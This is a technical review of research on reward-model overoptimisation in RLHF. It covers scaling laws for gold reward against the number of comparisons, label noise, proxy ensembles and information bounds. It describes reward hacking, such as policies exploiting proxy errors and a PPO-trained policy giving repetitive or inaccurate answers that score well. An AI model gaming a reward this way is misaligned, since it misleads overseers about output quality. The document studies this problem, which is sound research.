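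Their practical example of a compromise strategy is backtracking, in which a model stops to check and revise its reasoning. Backtracking is often unnecessary on a given problem but helps across many. For 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they took one correct answer with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to label which was better. It preferred the direct answer in a large majority of cases. This supports the claim that comparisons can penalise a useful strategy, though the labeller was a language model. Because both answers were correct by design, the test did not measure how much training on such labels would reduce accuracy.

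### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) conclude in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers should collect *cardinal* feedback, meaning labels that record how much better one response is than another. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another makes small stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each on two other prompts, so the second model wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no algorithm restricted to comparisons can always find the most preferred model.

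They reject the Bradley–Terry solution because it relies on how often people prefer one answer to another, which doesn't show how much the choice matters, and more data would not fix this. For example, nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, though the medical choice is far more important.

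Their method asks labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and trains the reward model to predict these amounts. With enough data to cover every prompt and pair of responses, the method finds the most preferred model if the stated amounts measure value correctly. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five labellers, who reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than choosing a response. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons. That test favours the model trained on the same kind of label, and nobody actually paid. The result therefore shows that the amounts are predictable, but not that they measure value correctly.

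A developer may not need many such labels. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the ratio below a constant by using the rankings plus a number of numerical ratings proportional to log²|S|.

### Information in a fixed objective

The models so far limit how much reward a developer can gain. Marklund and colleagues instead bound the information a proxy must contain for an agent to optimise it fully without doing harm. True rewards lie between −1 and 1. Let V₀ be the highest average reward of any policy chosen without information. Let V̄ be the average true reward from fully optimising the best proxy that carries no information about the true reward, and let s be the standard deviation of that reward. They assume that V̄ is not negative, and have in mind cases where V̄ and s are close to zero and V₀ is well above zero. A safety threshold V† lies between V̄ + s/2 and V₀.

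The *attainability* of an outcome is the probability that an agent with full knowledge of its environment can bring it about, averaged over possible environments. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome. If full optimisation of the proxy achieves an average true reward of at least V†, then

$$I(r;\hat r) \ge \frac1p\;D\big(V^\dagger\,\big\|\,\bar V+s/2\big), \qquad D(a\|b)=a\log\frac ab+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

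where I is the mutual information between true and proxy reward. The theorem requires the rewards of different outcomes to be independent and identically distributed, and also independent of what the environment makes attainable. The developer must fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.

A simplified version explains the factor 1/p. Suppose that one outcome in 100 is good, and that the outcomes fall at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. Nobody knows which one in advance, so the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in every group. Achieving this with probability 0.5 in each group takes D(0.5‖0.01), or 2.3 bits, per group, and 2.3 million bits in all. A label supplies at most one bit, so the developer needs at least 2.3 million comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, full optimisation could not achieve an average reward above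 0.13, and with 3 million the limit is 0.60.

Marklund and colleagues expect that much more information would be needed in practice. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, multiplied by millions or billions of contingencies. But the theorem counts the bits needed to identify some good outcome, not to describe one completely. That number reaches a terabyte only if good outcomes are rarer than one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. Good outcomes could be that rare among raw streams of data, most of which are meaningless. But a pretrained language model already excludes most of the meaningless streams, and its knowledge of what people want also counts towards the required information.

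The requirement also shrinks if the developer can give feedback after the agent has learned what is attainable. In the simplified version, the proxy then only has to be right about one group, which takes 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on such continual feedback, which their theorem does not cover.

Their result on limited capability, which they call Goldilocks' Law, needs hardly any information. It starts from policies that look equally good to an uninformed developer and reweights them by the exponential of λ times their expected proxy reward. At λ = 0, true reward rises with λ at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward across these policies. If the proxy is η times the true reward plus independent noise, the rate is η times the variance in true reward. This is positive for any positive η if the starting policies differ in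 true reward, so a small enough positive λ beats V₀. The theorem doesn't show how to find such a λ, and if the covariance is negative, raising λ from 0 lowers true reward.

### Where the predicted curves separate

The table compares three curves with illustrative constants, chosen so that each curve gives a gain of 0.40 at 600 comparisons and 1.00 at 300,000, the sizes of the smallest and largest datasets that Aouad and colleagues used.

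| M | Square-root-logarithmic law | Saturating power law | Permanent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3,000 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 30,000 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 300,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 million | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| 30 million | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

The formulas are −1.085 + 0.587√(log M), 1.243 − 3.03·M^(−0.2) and 1.028 − 15.4·M^(−1/2). The gold reward itself would allow a gain of 1.24 in both of the last two columns, but in the last one the labels limit the gain to 1.03.

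The first two curves differ by at most about 0.07 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, by 0.09 at 3 million, and by 0.20 at 30 million. An experiment with 600 to 300,000 comparisons needs errors well below 0.07 to tell them apart, and a smaller exponent would bring them even closer. The third curve already stands out at 3,000 comparisons, because it rises early and then flattens.

A flat curve alone does not show a permanent gap, because a linear reward with few features would produce the same numbers if 1.03 were the largest possible gain. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter must also select responses by the gold reward, with the same N or K, and check whether the proxy's gain levels off below that result. The obvious test of the first two curves is to fit both to the same data, but the four functions that Aouad and colleagues fitted all grow without limit.

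## Experiments that vary the number of clean comparisons

The main experiments on the number of comparisons, M, use a large gold model as an error-free labeller. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that proxies trained on more comparisons gain more gold reward, but they found no simple formula for the increase. Aouad and colleagues reported in 2026 that the peak gain rises linearly with √(log M). Their results are strong evidence against growth like M or √M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, but much weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M or a slowly saturating power law, because these three curves nearly coincide in that range.

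### Gold reward as a function of divergence

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models and the prompts of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Their main reference policy had 1.2 billion parameters, the gold model had 6 billion, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. The proxies were trained on 90,000 of these pairs and tested on the other 10,000. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier.

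For each proxy they measured gold reward at increasing divergence K from the reference policy. They describe the curves in terms of d = √K. For best-of-N, the formula is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-N formula, α is the initial slope, and β determines how quickly the curve bends down. Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, it reaches its maximum of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. The earlier example of labellers who overlook the harm of excess length gives exactly this curve under exponential tilting.

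In the reinforcement learning formula, the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. The formula cannot be right very close to the reference policy, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues tried versions with a finite slope, but these either predicted less well at large divergences or needed a third coefficient.

They chose both formulas by trial and error, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them. However, they settled on the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it in a new experiment up to N = 60,000, which extended the divergence from about 6 nats to about 10. The formula predicted the new gold scores well. The proxy scores were harder to predict, and none of the formulas they tried for them was satisfactory.

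With the data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every proxy size, and only β changed. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold reward for a given proxy size.

The reference policy also affects the gain. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from the same kind of proxy, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The gains measured at each M with one reference policy may therefore not carry over to a better one.

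Gao and colleagues also use the reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit of collecting comparisons in several rounds. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal steps and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each step. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each step gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total exceeds that of a single round by βd log k. They did not test this prediction. It also assumes that each round's reward model is as good as the one used in a single round. With a fixed total of M comparisons, each round's model would be trained on only M/k, and its coefficients would probably be worse.

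### The first 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 12 million parameters on different numbers of comparisons. For best-of-N, they also tried every combination of proxy size and data size. More comparisons led to higher gold reward and less overoptimisation, but they write that the coefficients' scaling with data size is "not as cleanly described" as their scaling with model size.

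The peak can follow a clear trend even when the coefficients do not. It depends on α²/(4β), and when α and β come from fitting the same curve, an overestimate of one tends to go with an overestimate of the other, so the errors partly cancel. Gao and colleagues plotted the highest gold score for each combination of proxy size and data size, but they did not fit a curve in M to those scores.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted held-out labels little better than chance, and optimising them raised gold reward very little. Above that threshold, all proxies improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to reach the threshold. Gao and colleagues warn that this last finding contradicts other results within OpenAI and could be an artefact of their set-up.

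A threshold could arise from too few training steps rather than too little data. To check this, Gao and colleagues compared proxies trained for four passes on 2,000 comparisons with proxies trained for one pass on 8,000, so both training runs processed the same number of examples.

| Training data | Validation loss | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.6861 | 0.0070 |
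| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.6839 | 0.0093 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.6549 | 0.0383 |

The chance-level loss is log 2, or about 0.6931. Three extra passes over the old data reduced the loss only 7% as much as the same number of new comparisons did, and they did not change the gold score, which the new comparisons raised substantially. In this range, new comparisons helped because of the information in them, and the number of steps hardly mattered.

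Gao and colleagues also hypothesised that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of model size and the amount of training data, and they found weak evidence for this. If they are right, a developer could estimate the value of further comparisons from held-out labels, which are much easier to obtain than gold scores.

### Several proxies from the same comparisons

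Coste, Anwar and colleagues reproduced the general shape of these curves with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a project that simulates human feedback. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Their full dataset had 46,000 prompts with one pair of responses each, and they trained on it for five passes. They varied the number of comparisons mainly with noisy labels, but one of their experiments with clean labels helps to interpret any curve plotted against M.

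Five proxies trained on the same comparisons differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. Best-of-N then used a combined score, such as the average of the five scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With error-free labels and proxies of 44 million parameters, the final gold reward was about 30% higher with combined scores than the average for proxies used individually.

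This improvement required no additional comparisons. The theorem of Aouad and colleagues concerns the best gain any method can achieve with M comparisons, and a single proxy evidently achieves less. A curve measured with single proxies therefore underestimates the gain the data could support, and its shape may partly reflect the training method. The 30% improvement is in gold reward at N = 12,500 rather than at each proxy's peak, so some of it may come from avoiding a decline after the peak.

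### The experiment of Aouad and colleagues

Aouad and colleagues used a more recent gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. Their proxies were Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with an added layer that outputs a single score. The reference policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

The training prompts were 1,000 opening messages in English from Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. About a third were about coding, 8% mathematics and 7% creative writing, and more than half had no topic label. The reference policy generated 600 responses to each prompt, which were grouped into 300 pairs, giving 300,000 comparisons in all. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and larger ones added more prompts in a fixed order. Training used each comparison once.

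For testing, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts and scored each response with the gold model and every proxy. They used these scores to calculate each proxy's peak gain under best-of-N.

Drawing new samples for every N would waste most of the responses, so all of these studies use a method from OpenAI's WebGPT project that averages over every possible subset. Suppose there are S responses, ranked from the lowest proxy score to the highest. The response at rank i wins a random subset of N if the subset contains it and the other N − 1 members all rank below it. The probability of this is

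$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{N-1}\Big/\binom{S}{N},$$

and the estimated gold reward is the average of the S gold scores with these weights. The top response has a weight of N/S. At N = 100 and S = 8,192 that is about 1%, so the estimate draws on many responses. At N = 4,096 the top response alone has half of the weight, and at N = 8,192 it has all of it.

Estimates at the largest N therefore depend on one response per prompt, or 128 responses in total. If the gold rewards of these responses have a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of their average is about 0.06. Comparisons between proxies are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because every proxy chooses from the same responses.

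### Four curves through ten points

To find the form of the curve, Aouad and colleagues took ten proxies of each size, trained on numbers of comparisons M between 600 and 300,000, spaced evenly in √(log M). They fitted a + b·f(M) to the ten peaks with four choices of f. Each fit has two free constants, so no choice is more flexible than another. For error-free labels, the table shows R², the share of the variation in the peaks that the fitted curve explains.

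| Proxy and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 4 billion, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

For √(log M), R² was also 0.989 for the 1.7-billion proxy with both methods and 0.972 for the 4-billion proxy with best-of-N. With error-free labels, √(log M) had the highest R² for every proxy size and method.

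Exponential tilting is only a limited check on the best-of-N result because it used the same proxies, responses and gold scores. At its strongest setting, it also picks the response with the highest proxy score out of all 8,192. Similar values of R² were therefore likely. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, which they list as future work.

They also used paired t-tests to compare the predictions of √(log M) with those of each of the other functions. The p-values below include Holm's correction, which makes it harder for one result among many to appear significant by chance.

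| Proxy and method | Against log M | Against √M | Against M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, best-of-N | 1.000 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.6 billion, tilting | 1.000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 4 billion, tilting | 0.002 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ |

The tests showed no difference between √(log M) and log M for the smallest proxy. For both larger proxies, √(log M) predicted significantly better than each alternative (p < 0.05).

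Ten points could hardly produce p-values as small as 10⁻³⁰, so the paired observations are presumably the 128 test prompts. If so, the tests indicate whether the same proxies would show the same pattern on other prompts, but not whether newly trained proxies would. This limit matters because the ten points for each size probably come from a single training run. The order of comparisons was fixed, the learning rate was constant and each comparison was used only once, so a proxy for a smaller M is the same as the full run stopped early, and Aouad and colleagues call some of their proxies "checkpoints". A single run usually improves smoothly, which tends to raise R² for any smooth curve.

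√(log M) and log M nearly tie because each is close to a linear function of the other over this range of M. At ten points spaced evenly in √(log M), a straight line in one explains 99.8% of the variation in the other. If both curves rise from 0.40 at 600 comparisons to 1.00 at 300,000, they never differ by more than 0.025 in between. Even at 30 million comparisons, they differ by only 0.09, with log M at 1.44 and √(log M) at 1.35.

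The saturating power law was not among the four functions, but we can calculate what results it would have produced. The first two rows of the next table show the R² that each of the four functions would have if the ten peaks lay exactly on a given curve. The last two rows repeat reported values.

| Peaks | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly on a + b√(log M) | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.817 | 0.596 |
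| Exactly on a saturating power law with exponent 0.2 | 0.985 | 0.971 | 0.718 | 0.489 |
| Reported, 0.6 billion, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| Reported, 4 billion, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results for the smallest proxy are close to the first row, as the square-root-logarithmic law predicts, but those for the 4-billion proxy are closer to the second row. Random measurement error would lower all four R² values by roughly the same proportion, so it is unlikely to reduce the R² for M from 0.596 to 0.476 while leaving the R² for √(log M) at 0.970. The peaks of the largest proxy seem to level off more strongly than √(log M) does. Of the four functions, √(log M) levels off most, so it would fit best even if the true curve had a ceiling.

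A high R² for √(log M) is therefore poor evidence against a ceiling. Data from a saturating power law with an exponent of 0.1 would fit √(log M) with an R² of 0.998. The results do count against a fast approach to a ceiling, because the R² would be only about 0.89 if the shortfall from the ceiling shrank like 1/√M.

The constant a also makes the test easier to pass. In the theory, the gain is proportional to √(log(pM)) with no added constant, so a stands in for the unknown overlap p. A test closer to the theory would fit p directly and check whether the fitted value is plausible.

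### Prompts and training steps

The number of prompts in this experiment grew with M. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so increasing M from 600 to 300,000 also increased the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000. A proxy trained on two prompts may have had no mathematics questions in its training data, and its peak depends heavily on which two prompts came first. Some of the later improvement may come from the variety of prompts, and the same number of additional comparisons on the original prompts might have helped much less.

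The form of the law also depends on whether the number of comparisons, M, or the number of prompts matters. A law in log M keeps the same form, because the logarithm of the number of prompts is log M minus log 300, and the constant a absorbs the difference. For a law in the square root of the logarithm, the form changes. At the ten values of M, the square root of the log of the number of prompts levels off more strongly than √(log M), although a straight line in one explains 99% of the variation in the other. The theory is compatible with both quantities, since pM equals the number of prompts if p is 1/300.

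Gao and colleagues did not vary the number of comparisons separately from the number of prompts either, nor did Coste and colleagues, whose datasets had one pair per prompt. Aouad and colleagues could do so with their comparison data by keeping all 1,000 prompts and varying the number of comparisons per prompt from 1 to 300.

Which pairs are compared can matter as well as how many. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* compares several ways of choosing 40,000 pairs, although its labels contain Bradley–Terry noise. In one test, the gold model ranked ten responses to each prompt, and the middle two formed the pair. Proxies trained on these pairs often failed to raise gold reward. Pairing responses from different prompts raised it substantially, because the responses differed more in quality. Randomly chosen pairs had a similar average quality gap to the middle-ranked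 pairs, so ordinary datasets may have the same weakness. The harm is probably smaller with error-free labels, since even close pairs are labelled correctly. Aouad and colleagues chose pairs in the same way for every M, so their method of choosing would not by itself make the curve bend, but a different method might change its height or slope.

The number of training steps also grew with M. Each update to the proxy used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. With the AdamW optimiser, the first update changes each parameter by at most about the learning rate, 0.00001, while the weights of the new scoring layer started at random values with a standard deviation of 0.02. The gain at M = 600 may therefore be low partly because the proxy had hardly begun to train.

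This could also explain the results for the 4-billion proxy. Suppose the peaks follow √(log M) exactly, except that the one at 600 comparisons is too low by a quarter of the total rise. The R² would then be 0.97 for √(log M) and 0.52 for M, not far from the reported values. Refitting the curves without the smallest datasets could show which explanation is right.

Gao and colleagues' four-pass control partly addresses this problem. Extra steps on old data did not replace new data between 2,000 and 8,000 comparisons, so steps alone probably did not produce the growth in gold reward. However, their proxies were still close to chance in that range, and the control does not test whether 500 steps are enough for 300,000 comparisons. For comparison, Coste and colleagues trained for about 7,200 steps at the same learning rate, making five passes over 46,000 comparisons in batches of 32.

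Aouad and colleagues chose the learning rate in pilot runs with 75,000 comparisons, where 0.00001 consistently led to a lower validation loss than 0.000002. They then used 0.00001 for every M. Too few training steps could explain why the higher rate did better, but they also report that a broad range of rates worked in preliminary tests. Training with smaller batches would test this explanation directly. In batches of 6, the smallest dataset would allow 100 updates without repeating a comparison.

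The results do not show the threshold that Gao and colleagues found. If the peaks had stayed flat up to about 2,000 comparisons and then risen linearly with √(log M), the R² for that function would have been about 0.96, not the reported 0.992. The newer proxies may need fewer comparisons because their pretraining was better.

### The cap on N and the shape of gold rewards

A proxy trained on more comparisons usually allows more optimisation before gold reward falls. In the best-of-N formula of Gao and colleagues, gold reward peaks after more optimisation when extra data raises α or lowers β. The cap at N = 8,192 may therefore have been too low to reach the true peaks of the best proxies. This error would be largest for large M and large proxies, making the curve level off too early. It is a third possible reason for the pattern in the 4-billion results, besides a real ceiling and an undertrained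 smallest proxy.

Gao and colleagues' experiment with N = 60,000 shows that larger N is feasible and that a formula fitted at smaller N can predict the result, but it doesn't show where the Qwen3 proxies peak. Testing larger N takes a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 processors to generate and score 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts.

The shape of the gold reward distribution also affects the curve. The square root in the law relies on normally distributed rewards, which have zero skewness. On the four test prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, which they picked without looking at the rewards, the gold scores had a skewness between −0.22 and −0.75. A left-skewed distribution usually has a thinner upper tail, so the best of N responses improves more slowly than √(log N). Gao and colleagues rescaled their gold scores to a variance of 1, which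 does not change the shape of the distribution.

Aouad and colleagues take the law's good fit, even though the rewards are not normal, as a sign that it is robust, but the fit could equally have little to do with the theory's mechanism. If gold rewards have thin upper tails, even a perfect proxy would produce a curve that levels off. They could test for this effect without new data, because they already have gold scores for all 8,192 responses to each test prompt. Selecting by gold score at the same values of N would show the highest possible gain and how much of it each proxy achieves.

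### Independent tests

As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of this experiment or a reply to it. Gao and colleagues charted the maximum gold score for each data size, and those scores could be used for a first check of the results. They come from different models, different prompts and an older gold model, though the largest training set had only 90,000 comparisons.

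Fitting the curves to only the smaller datasets and using them to predict the peak at 300,000 comparisons would be a harder test than R². Gao and colleagues tested their formula for best-of-N in much the same way. Suppose the peak gain is 0.40 at 600 comparisons and 0.82 at 38,400. For 300,000 comparisons, log M predicts 1.03, √(log M) predicts 1.00, and the saturating power law with an exponent of 0.2 predicts 0.93. With 128 test prompts, the standard error is about 0.06 per peak, which might be too large to separate even the last two predictions. A thousand prompts would reduce the standard error to about 0.02, and several training runs for each M would show how much the peaks vary for other reasons.

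## Experiments with noisy preference labels

Random label errors lower the gold reward that a proxy can gain, and can make gold reward start to fall at a smaller N. With a third of the labels wrong, the peak gain still grows with the number of comparisons, M. The size of the loss is less certain, because the main studies show gold reward under noise only in charts. The experiments cover Bradley–Terry noise, uniform flips and randomly replaced ratings, but not systematic label error, which more comparisons cannot remove.

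### A third of the labels wrong

Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with Bradley–Terry labels for the proxies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. For each of the 300,000 pairs, they drew a label at random, with a probability that depended on the difference in raw gold scores, and kept it throughout training. The noisy labels differed from the clean ones in 33.6% of pairs, so even a perfect proxy would agree with only about two thirds of the noisy labels.

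Each noisy run had the same starting weights, order of comparisons and test responses as the clean run, so at any given M the clean and noisy proxies differ only in the labels they were trained on. The experiments used one noise level and one random draw of labels. They did not include a noisy run for the 4-billion proxy, whose peaks levelled off most with clean labels.

The table gives R² for the noisy runs, with the clean value for √(log M) in the second column.

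| Proxy and method | √(log M), clean | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6 billion, tilting | 0.991 | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion, best-of-N | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7 billion, tilting | 0.989 | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |

The noisy runs support slow growth in M but don't favour √(log M) over log M. For the smaller proxy, log M fits slightly better, but the paired tests found no significant difference (p = 0.39 for best-of-N and 0.71 for tilting). For the 1.7-billion proxy, √(log M) predicted significantly better than log M with clean labels, but not with noisy labels and tilting (p = 1.00). Growth like √M or M still fits much worse. The R² range of 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract covers only the clean runs.

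Aouad and colleagues consider the looser fit consistent with their theorem for noisy labels, which predicts the same growth rate only at larger M. They suggest that more comparisons would average out the noise and bring the peaks closer to the curve. They may be right, but the theorem offers little support for this. At this noise level, its asymptotic guarantee is vacuous until M exceeds 10³², so a much worse fit would be equally consistent with it.

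### The loss in peak gold reward

A developer cares more about how much reward is lost to noise than about how well a curve fits, and R² measures only the fit. If noise halved the gain at every M, R² would stay the same. Aouad and colleagues plot the noisy and clean peaks, along with full best-of-N curves for the smallest proxy at 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons, but they give no numerical values for any of them.

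The R² values give a rough bound on the loss of growth. For the smaller proxy under best-of-N, √(log M) left 0.8% of the variation unexplained with clean labels and 4.9% with noisy ones. This could be because the peaks scatter more widely around the curve or because the curve rises less. If the scatter was at least as large with noisy labels as with clean ones, the noisy curve must have risen at least 40% as much as the clean one between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The same calculation gives 54% for the 1.7-billion proxy.

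Noise therefore did not stop the growth, but based on these figures it could have reduced it by anywhere from nothing to more than half. The ten pairs of peaks for each proxy would be enough to determine the reduction.

### Uniform flips and an earlier decline

Coste and colleagues had already tested noisy labels in 2023, in a setting modelled on that of Gao and colleagues. They reversed 25% of the labels, regardless of the gap in reward between the two responses. They chose this rate because human annotators typically agree on 60–75% of pairs. If two labellers each made independent errors on 25% of pairs, they would agree on 62.5% of them, which is near the noisy end of that range.

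With clean labels, they found overoptimisation difficult to observe up to N = 12,500, the largest feasible number of samples, so they used noisy labels to make it visible. With 25% of labels flipped, the gold reward from single proxies declined within the same range. A developer with noisier labels may therefore have to stop optimising earlier and accept a lower peak.

The Gaussian theory of best-of-N does not predict this decline, since noise there lowers the gain but never reverses it. The flipped labels must have produced errors of another kind, and a reinforcement learning experiment suggests that these errors grow outside the training data. Coste and colleagues measured how much the scores of five proxies disagreed while a policy learned to maximise their average score. With noisy labels, the variance between the scores started much higher than with clean labels, and it grew about 2.5-fold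 during training as the policy moved away from the reference policy and the proxies' training data.

The size of the loss again appears only in charts, but two reported percentages allow an estimate. The best combined scores gave a final gold reward about 30% higher than single proxies did with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. If the combined scores did no better with noisy labels than with clean ones, noise reduced the single proxies' final gold reward by at least a quarter (1.30/1.75 = 0.74).

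That is much more than the inverse-square rule implies. Under that rule, 46,000 comparisons with 25% flips are equivalent to 11,500 clean ones, and a gain strictly proportional to √(log M) would fall by only 7%. Part of the difference arises because the estimate uses gold reward at N = 12,500, so it includes the decline after the peak. Repeated training on the same labels may also contribute. Coste and colleagues trained for five passes over the data, which gives a proxy several chances to memorise wrong labels, while Aouad and colleagues used each label once.

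### Combining several proxies

Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five proxies to try to prevent optimisation from exploiting one proxy's mistakes. Besides averaging the five scores, they tried two cautious rules: taking the lowest score, and subtracting λ times the variance of the scores from the average.

Suppose that one response receives scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and another receives 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 5.0. The second has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0, only because one proxy overrates it. Its lowest score is 0.1, while the first's is 0.9. With λ = 0.5, the penalty lowers the second response's combined score to −0.6 and barely changes the first's. Both cautious rules therefore choose the first response.

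In best-of-N with 25% of labels flipped, averaging still led to overoptimisation, while the two cautious rules showed none up to N = 12,500. The 75% improvement is large partly because noise had lowered the baseline. The gain is more modest when measured by win rate, the share of prompts on which the policy optimised with the combined score had a higher gold score than one optimised with a single proxy. For proxies with 44 million parameters, the win rates were as follows.

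| Combined score | Best-of-N, clean | Best-of-N, 25% flips | Reinforcement learning, clean | Reinforcement learning, 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 54.9% | 57.8% | 58.1% | 60.2% |
| Lowest | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Average minus penalty | 57.2% | 58.2% | 60.2% | 63.0% |

Noise increased the advantage of combining proxies by one to three percentage points. For reinforcement learning, the win rates against different single proxies had a standard deviation of about three points, so these increases are uncertain.

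The advantage was much larger for proxies with 1.3 billion parameters. With 25% of labels flipped and best-of-N, their combined scores won 71–74% of the time. The plain average did about as well as the cautious rules, so most of the benefit there came from averaging rather than caution. Larger proxies may gain more from averaging because they memorise more of the flipped labels, each in a slightly different way, and averaging cancels some of the resulting errors. The study did not test this explanation.

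Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm, for reinforcement learning. Without a divergence penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented overoptimisation without noticeably lowering gold reward. Single proxies needed a coefficient 20 times as large, which lowered gold reward substantially. The result held when training continued for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

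The divergences reported for PPO, up to about 150, are not comparable with the 8.4 nats of best-of-12,500, because the PPO estimator averages half the square of the log probability ratio. This average is close to the KL divergence only when the two policies are similar. For example, a log ratio of 17 would give an estimate of about 145.

Ensembles also helped at every training-set size tried with 25% of labels flipped, and in a further check with 35% flipped, so they complement more data rather than replace it. Adding a fourth proxy improved results noticeably over three, but a fifth added little.

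Ensembles cannot remove errors that all their members share. The five proxies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labels, including the same flipped ones. If every proxy overrates long answers, the scores agree and neither cautious rule applies a penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues say in the title of a 2023 paper, which Aouad and colleagues cite, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" (a broader term for exploiting a flawed reward).

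A second limitation is that a higher gold score does not guarantee a correct answer, because a gold model of 7 billion parameters may not detect factual mistakes. In one example from the experiment, policies were asked for the airport nearest to Seattle. A policy trained with PPO on a single proxy kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. Policies trained on the cautious ensembles avoided this repetition, but their four answers put the airport 10.7, 23.7, 43 and about 70 miles from the city.

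### Six levels of noise

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) varied the noise rate more widely in a study of over 12,000 runs. Their paper, *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, is the conference version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The labels had Bradley–Terry-type noise at six levels, which made between 5% and 38% of them wrong. The runs covered six language models, two sets of prompts (helpfulness and harmlessness) and five random seeds.

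So many runs were practical because the proxies were very small. A fixed language model converted each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the proxy was a three-layer network or a set of decision trees that took this embedding as input. Performance was measured by gold reward under best-of-500 on about 2,300 test prompts per set.

Sun and colleagues compared the usual pairwise loss with a simpler method, which trains a classifier to predict from a single response whether that response won its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning are used as the reward. Since a response with a higher gold reward wins more often against a random opponent, an accurate classifier ranks the responses to a prompt correctly, even though its scores are not the true rewards.

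Gold reward fell as the error rate rose, but it fell less for the classifiers than for the pairwise models. The pairwise models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and better or equally well at about 14%. At around 30% and above, the classifiers generally did better. The best training method therefore depends on how noisy the labels are, and a method chosen in experiments with clean labels may be the wrong one for human data.

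Sun and colleagues suggest that the classifier does better because its target is easier, since the chance of beating an average opponent varies less than the chance of beating a particular one. This simpler target omits some information, which would explain why the pairwise models do better when labels are accurate. Sun and colleagues offered this explanation after seeing the results. All networks used the same training hyperparameters, so tuning each network separately might remove some of the difference.

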